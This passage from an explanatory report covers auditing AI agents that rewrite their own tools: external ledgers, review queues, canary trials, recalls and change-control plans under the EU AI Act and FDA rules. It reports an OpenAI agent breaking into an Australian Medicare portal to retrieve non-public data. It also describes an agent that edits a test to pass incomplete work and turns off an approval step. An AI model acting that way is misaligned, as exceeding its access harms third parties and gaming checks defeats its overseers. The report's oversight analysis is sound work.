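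Logs can also be incomplete without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, rejects a reply if the model requests several tools at once, then asks it to request only one. The saved record omits both the rejected reply and the harness's message. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the records lacked tool calls the model had made. Dai and colleagues found these gaps only because they kept a separate record outside the harness.

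Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for having a separate record to check it against. When Dai and colleagues made one small change in each of 115 records, the most accurate AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

The outside record, which Dai and colleagues call a *ledger*, contains all messages between the harness and the model, the programs the harness starts and the files it changes. A program compares the ledger with the harness's own log to find events missing from the log, and log entries that may be invented because nothing in the ledger matches them.

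In a test with rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The test covered only five harnesses and 14 short tasks, so longer and more varied work could be harder to check. But all 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined rely only on the harness's own records, so even an imperfect second record would improve auditing substantially.

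The bank already provides a second record of each payment. A payment that appears on the bank statement but not in the agent's log may mean the log is incomplete, while one that appears only in the log may have failed. But if employees use the same bank login as the agent, the statement may not show who made an unlogged payment. A separate login for the agent would make it possible to tell.

An auditor can't fully verify the composition record using the ledger and the bank. All three versions of `read_sheet` could run inside the same program, so an observer outside it would see the file being opened but might not know which version opened it. The gate on tool calls described earlier could record the version, since the agent can't edit the gate. Such a gate needn't slow the agent much. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking each action and writing a tamper-evident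 record of it before it runs.

### The limits of replay

DeepSeek's session log lets users replay a run. Redisplaying the recorded steps is reliable, but rerunning the agent from the same starting point may lead to different actions.

Rerunning an agent may not reproduce the original run, because a model's output usually has an element of chance. If each of 40 steps independently had a 95% chance of coming out the same, the whole run would repeat exactly only about 13% of the time. Remote services also change, so a website may have new content and an exchange rate from last month may no longer be available. If the original run made a payment, the investigator shouldn't repeat it.

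A third problem is that the provider may have changed or retired the model. The auditing system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records both the model name the user requested and the one the provider reported, because the same name may not refer to the same model each time. Comparing the two names can reveal some substitutions, but a retired model is still unavailable. A company that runs its own model can avoid the problem by keeping the weights.

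The investigator can often avoid these limits by rerunning only part of the task. For the wrong payment, they can run just `read_sheet` on the saved spreadsheet, without calling the model or the bank. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) uses a similar approach to evaluate research agents. It keeps the model's outputs, tool results and software versions from each run, so researchers can score the run again without using the model.

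It's harder to establish whether the agent would have paid the right amount with a correct `read_sheet`. If the same model is still available, the investigator can replace 1,250 with 12.50 in the saved text and run the next step 100 times. If the model tries to pay €12.50 in 98 of those runs, the wrong figure very probably caused the wrong payment, but this doesn't establish what the model would have done on that occasion.

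### Are tool changes easier to audit than weight changes?

An agent can also improve through further training, which changes the model's weights. Wei and colleagues argue that changes to a harness are easier to inspect than changes to weights because people can read the code and instructions and compare versions. In the payment example, a programmer could find the faulty line in $F_2$ within minutes. Retraining could change billions of weights, none of which would clearly correspond to the rule "treat every dot as a thousands separator", so finding out how the model's behaviour had changed could take separate experiments.

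Zhou and colleagues similarly find that changes deeper in an agent tend to affect more of its decisions and are harder to trace or reverse. They list 14 coding products that keep what they learn, and none publicly offers to update the model's weights from a user's code. Companies may have other reasons for not offering this, such as the cost of training, but it means auditors of these products mostly face changes they could read.

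One objection is that readable changes accumulate. Wei and colleagues note that temporary workarounds can become permanent rules as users lose track of them. Later changes can also build on earlier mistakes. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which removing harmful skills recovered only part of the lost performance, because newer skills had inherited their errors.

Changes can also interact. Gertler and colleagues give the example of an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to write files, then turns off the approval step for that tool. Each edit might look minor if reviewed separately, but together they remove much of the protection. Finding which combination caused a problem can take a lot of testing, because ten independent edits can produce 1,024 combinations.

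The most serious objection is that an auditor can't tell from reading code how a model will use it. Shao and colleagues found that agents can use a sound tool unsafely. Gertler and colleagues cite a test on 169 software problems in which one set of harness changes raised the number solved by the same model from 43 to 72. Someone could have read every line of those changes beforehand without being able to predict that result.

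It is therefore easier to establish what changed, who changed it and how to undo it for a tool change than for a weight change. Predicting how either will affect the agent's behaviour still takes experiments.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records have to help identify risks and substantial modifications to the system. Article 19 requires *providers*, the companies responsible for developing the systems, to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for *deployers*, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws can change these periods.

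These duties cover only high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring or in medical devices. An agent that pays routine invoices would probably not be covered. The EU also postponed the rules in July 2026. Zhao and colleagues give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices.

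The Act also leaves much of the design open. Zhao and colleagues note that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that it doesn't require hash chains or other cryptographic protection. Gertler and colleagues found that neither the AI Act nor the AI laws in Colorado and South Korea prescribe a common record of the harness. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps, but two relevant ones, ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1, were still awaiting final approval in September 2026.

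Six months may also be too short for tools that an agent keeps rewriting. If an annual review in December finds a wrong payment from January, the company may already have deleted the only record of which version of `read_sheet` handled the invoice. It could avoid this by keeping the composition record, the old tool versions and the relevant files for at least as long as somebody might dispute the payment.

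## Whether checking can keep pace with tool changes

Keeping all the records for years doesn't help if nobody has time to read them. An agent can write a new version of `read_sheet` in minutes, but a person may need most of an hour to review it. Whether oversight keeps up depends on how quickly the harness records a change, somebody reviews it before use, and somebody notices harm that the review missed.

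Only the recording of tool changes is automatic. A gate on tool calls can write a log entry in a few milliseconds, so the record can keep up with almost any number of changes. Checking a change takes computing time, test tasks and often a person's attention. Noticing harm can take the longest, because people may not know to look for it.

### A queue of forty revisions a day

Suppose a company's agents produce 40 tool revisions a day, and its one reviewer can check 12. The backlog grows by 28 a day. After 30 days it holds 840 revisions, and a new one waits 70 days for review. The company can hire three more reviewers, make fewer changes or accept some changes without human review.

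If it sends 80% of the revisions to automatic checks, 32 go to the checks and eight to the reviewer. Suppose 1 in 200 of those 32 is harmful and the checks catch 87% of the harmful ones, which is about how often the sandbox described earlier caught real malicious skills. The number of days between harmful revisions that get through is then

$$\frac{1}{32 \times \frac{1}{200} \times 0.13} \approx 48$$

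Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Days between harmful revisions that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 48 |
| The checks catch 97% | 208 |
| The checks catch 77% | 27 |
| Twice as many revisions arrive | 24 |
| 1 in 2,000 is harmful | 481 |
| 1 in 20 is harmful | 5 |

The share of harmful revisions matters most, because it could plausibly vary tenfold or more and the company can't choose it. The share also depends on what counts as harmful. Security researchers found weaknesses in 24% of the tools that EVOLVE had written but not yet audited. If the company counted every such weakness as harmful and its own revisions had them at the same rate, about one harmful revision would get through every day.

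The example also assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake and that the checks raise few false alarms. The reviewer can handle only four more revisions a day, so the backlog returns if the checks flag more than about one in eight of the 32. At the same rate as when it blocked 41 of 107 harmless components, the pattern scanner would send the reviewer about 12 revisions a day, and the backlog would grow by eight a day.

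Even without false alarms, a reviewer needs some spare capacity. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and variable review times, the average time from submission to decision is $1/(c-a)$ days, where $c$ is the number of revisions the reviewer can clear in a day and $a$ is the number that arrive. For a reviewer who can clear 12 revisions a day, the average is a quarter of a day when eight arrive daily and a full day when 11 do.

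### A company that doubled its output

The queue is an invented example, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within twelve months, measured by the number of merged *pull requests*. These are proposed code changes that somebody normally reviews before they become part of the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

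Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline. The company's total rose to 3.1 times the baseline, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load about doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
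| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without a comment. The company had more code to review, but people did not carefully read much more of it.

The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

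These rates can't show that quality held up, however. The merge rate measures the share of changes that pass review, and review had become more automated. The revert rate misses faults that nobody notices, and when the number of changes triples, a flat rate means three times as many reverts. He et al. warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. Most of these changes were also to the company's products, whereas a fault in an agent's own tool could affect every later task that uses it.

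Review time is another poor guide. At this company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. In open-source projects, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, possibly because they were narrower. But changes can also merge quickly because nobody else reviewed them. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged open-source pull requests by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

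### How long harm can go unnoticed

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public data. The delays in this case are relevant here whether or not the agent had changed its tools. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, based on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

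| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security team sees the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It therefore had some record of what the agent did, but took up to 54 days to find the breach. Another 29 days passed before it emailed the agency, using an inbox for tips from the public. Staff found the email during a daily check almost 36 hours later.

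Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the agency's own systems hadn't detected the breach either, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days, but most of the remaining 34 depended on people passing on what they knew.

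These delays matter for the queue because the average number of harmful tools in use equals the rate at which they get through multiplied by the average time they stay in use. If one gets through every 48 days and the company takes 54 days to notice and remove it, about one harmful tool is in use at any time. Noticing within five days would reduce that to about 0.1. **Halving the time to notice and remove a harmful tool reduces exposure as much as halving the number that get through.**

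### Keeping temporary tools apart

The company could shorten the queue by sending only permanent tools to the reviewer. Zhou and colleagues compare three points at which an agent can adopt a change. During a task, the agent can respond to fresh feedback, but it has evidence from only part of one task. After the task, it can use the whole run and the final result. Waiting for several tasks provides the broadest evidence but delays the benefit and creates more chances to fit the change to the test tasks. They consider adoption during a task appropriate when the change is narrow and reversible.

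A harness can enforce this by running temporary tools in a sandbox without network access or private data, and unloading them when the task ends. It would keep a copy of each tool for the audit trail but not reload it without a review. If 30 of the 40 daily revisions were temporary, the reviewer could check the other ten in a day.

The agent would have to write some tools again, so it would lose the savings Codex got from reusing its spreadsheet tools. A temporary tool can also do lasting harm, because unloading it doesn't correct any wrong figures it produced.

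### Reviewing by level of risk

In the queue example, the company still has to decide which eight revisions the reviewer reads. What the tool can access or affect is a better basis for choosing than the size of the edit, because changing one line can add a new recipient to `send_mail`. As with renewing permissions, a person could review the changes that affect private data, money or messages to outsiders, and leave the rest to automatic checks.

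The risk levels, like the privacy labels, belong in the protected core and need to account for combinations of tools, such as `read_sheet` and `send_mail`. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and tracking which code people no longer read.

The reviewer's four spare places could go to a random sample of the changes that passed the automatic checks. If a share $f$ of them is faulty and the reviewer spots every fault, the number of reviews needed for a probability $p$ of finding at least one is

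$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

In the example, the checks remove most harmful revisions, so only about 1 in 1,500 of the revisions that pass is harmful. Reviewers would need to sample about 3,500 of them to have a 90% chance of finding a harmful one, which would take 880 days at four reviews a day. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare attacks, but it works well for widespread problems. If a quarter of the revisions were faulty, nine reviews would give the same 90% chance of finding one.

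Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose sampling work to test whether the people responsible for it still understand it. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the team to explain it without AI assistance. If the team failed, any release that depended on that work would pause until the team fixed the problem. For an agent's tools, an auditor might ask whoever approved `read_sheet` how the tool handles an unfamiliar number format.

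At a failure rate of 25%, 17 such audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but at 5% it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to check more carefully if they might be audited, citing an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did so. But the audits take up the time of experts, who may already be the bottleneck.

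### Trials on real work

A company can also test a new version on real work before relying on it. In a *shadow trial*, the new version processes the same requests as the old one, but nobody uses its results. In a *canary trial*, the new version handles a small share of the real work and the old one handles the rest.

Suppose `read_sheet` handles 200 files a day and a new version misreads 1 in 100. A trial needs 299 files for a 95% chance of showing at least one error. A shadow trial processes that many in a day and a half, and no wrong figures reach users. A canary trial on 5% of the files takes 30 days, and about three wrong figures reach users.

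The shadow trial is faster here but takes about twice as much computation, because both versions process every file. It is also hard to use for tools that act on the outside world, since a shadow payment tool mustn't make real payments. Both kinds of trial depend on somebody recognising an error, and a difference between the versions may instead be the correction that the new version was meant to make.

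Trials also limit how fast tools can change. If 40 revisions a day each needed a 30-day canary trial, the company would be running 1,200 trials at once. Many would affect one another, so it would be hard to tell which revision had caused a problem. Wei and colleagues recommend staged rollout because it helps contain faults, but a company that uses it widely must accept fewer changes.

### Limiting the rate of change

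The simplest rule is to admit no more revisions than the company can check, which is 12 a day in the example. The agent can still write 40, and the host can use test results to choose which to submit, much as PluginRSI's offline search does.

Limiting the number of revisions delays good changes as well as bad ones, so urgent security fixes need a separate route. Agents may also combine several changes into one revision to stay under the limit. Each revision should therefore have a size limit too, or the reviewer could get 12 revisions that each take a day to read.

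A fixed number can also become outdated when reviewers leave or the code gets harder to understand. The pause that Bodkin and colleagues propose after a failed audit would adapt better to such changes, because it depends on whether people understand the work.

### When another model does the reviewing

Automated reviewers can read as many changes as a company is willing to pay for. Their main weakness is that they may miss the same faults as the model that wrote the tool, or as one another. Suppose two automated reviewers each miss 13% of harmful revisions. If $m$ is that miss rate and $r$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

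$$m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

If two reviewers' misses are uncorrelated, 1.7% of harmful revisions get past both, or about one every 370 days. With a correlation of 0.5, 7.3% get past both, or one every 85 days. If the reviewers always miss the same revisions, one gets through every 48 days, the same as with a single reviewer.

Using different models may lower the correlation between reviewers' errors, but models can have similar training data and make similar mistakes. Giving two reviewers the same instructions also makes their errors more correlated. Wei and colleagues warn that faulty procedures shared across teams may cause errors that occur together and go undetected.

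A company can measure the correlation by planting known faults and counting how many both reviewers miss. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal called *oversight red-teaming*, in which an organisation directs an AI system to sabotage its work and sees whether the usual safeguards catch the sabotage. Such tests cover only the kinds of fault the testers thought of.

### Recalling a bad version

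If a harmful tool gets past every check, the company has to withdraw it everywhere. Suppose 300 agents have loaded a faulty `read_sheet`. Wei and colleagues list four steps: identify who uses the faulty version, withdraw it, restore the work that depended on it, and investigate any unauthorised actions.

If every agent sends its entries to a central log, a composition record makes the first step a simple search. Withdrawing the version is harder. An agent that checks a list of withdrawn versions only when it loads a tool could keep running the faulty one for days. One solution is to make each agent renew its permission to use the tool every hour, so that a withdrawn version stops working within that time. But an agent that can't reach the server to renew its permission must stop work, even if its tools are sound.

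Like a rollback, the recall has to cover anything derived from the faulty version, which Wei and colleagues say includes skills, memories and cached results. They add that people harmed by a service failure or data leak may need compensation even after the software works again.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices face a similar problem when software improves after they have approved it. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with its device. Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in 2022. Under the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

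Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. For example, a company whose software looks for tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from additional scanners and release the new version only if it misses no more tumours than before. The FDA expects the planned changes to keep the device within its intended use and to be specific enough to test.

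The EU's AI Act has a similar rule in Article 43(4). After a *substantial modification*, a high-risk system must go through a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

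It isn't clear whether an agent with fixed weights "continues to learn", in the EU AI Act's terms, when it stores new tools. This may not matter much, since the Act's general definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes the provider planned. Unplanned changes carry more legal risk. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies another provider's high-risk system can take on the provider's duties, and a tool written by the company's agent might count as such a modification.

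Most office agents fall outside both sets of rules, but a company could adopt the same idea for its own tools. A plan for `read_sheet` might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Support for new number, date and currency formats |
| Fixed limits | Reads only the sales folder, has no network access, and keeps the same inputs and outputs |
| Required test | More correct totals on fresh files, with a maximum loss for any region |
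| If the test fails | The old version stays in use |

A person would approve the plan once, and a program could then admit every revision that met it. The work would shift from reading each revision to writing a good plan and finding enough fresh files for the tests. A small gain can require thousands of files. A mistake in the plan affects every revision the program admits, so the company should review the plan regularly.

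### Can a plan cover a tool nobody has imagined?

A plan that lists specific changes can't cover a tool that nobody thought of, but one that sets limits on tools might. Suppose an agent writes a tool that predicts which regional offices will send in their sales figures late. Nobody asked for it, but it reads only the sales folder, has no network access and returns text. The harness can enforce those limits regardless of the tool's purpose.

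A test of predictions is harder to arrange in advance. The company has held-out files with correct totals, but it doesn't have a set of late and punctual offices to check predictions against. Somebody has to decide what counts as a good prediction and collect the data, and by then a person is reviewing the new tool anyway. Meeting a general requirement that old tasks still work would show only that the tool hadn't broken anything.

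The tool may also change the agent's purpose, and limits on folders or network access would not prevent that. If managers used the predictions to judge employees' performance, the agent could become a high-risk system under the AI Act, which covers the monitoring and evaluation of workers.

A plan could still let the agent use such a tool temporarily, mark its output as untested, and have a person decide whether to keep the tool. The plan could admit the tool permanently without that decision only by dropping the requirement to show that the tool works.
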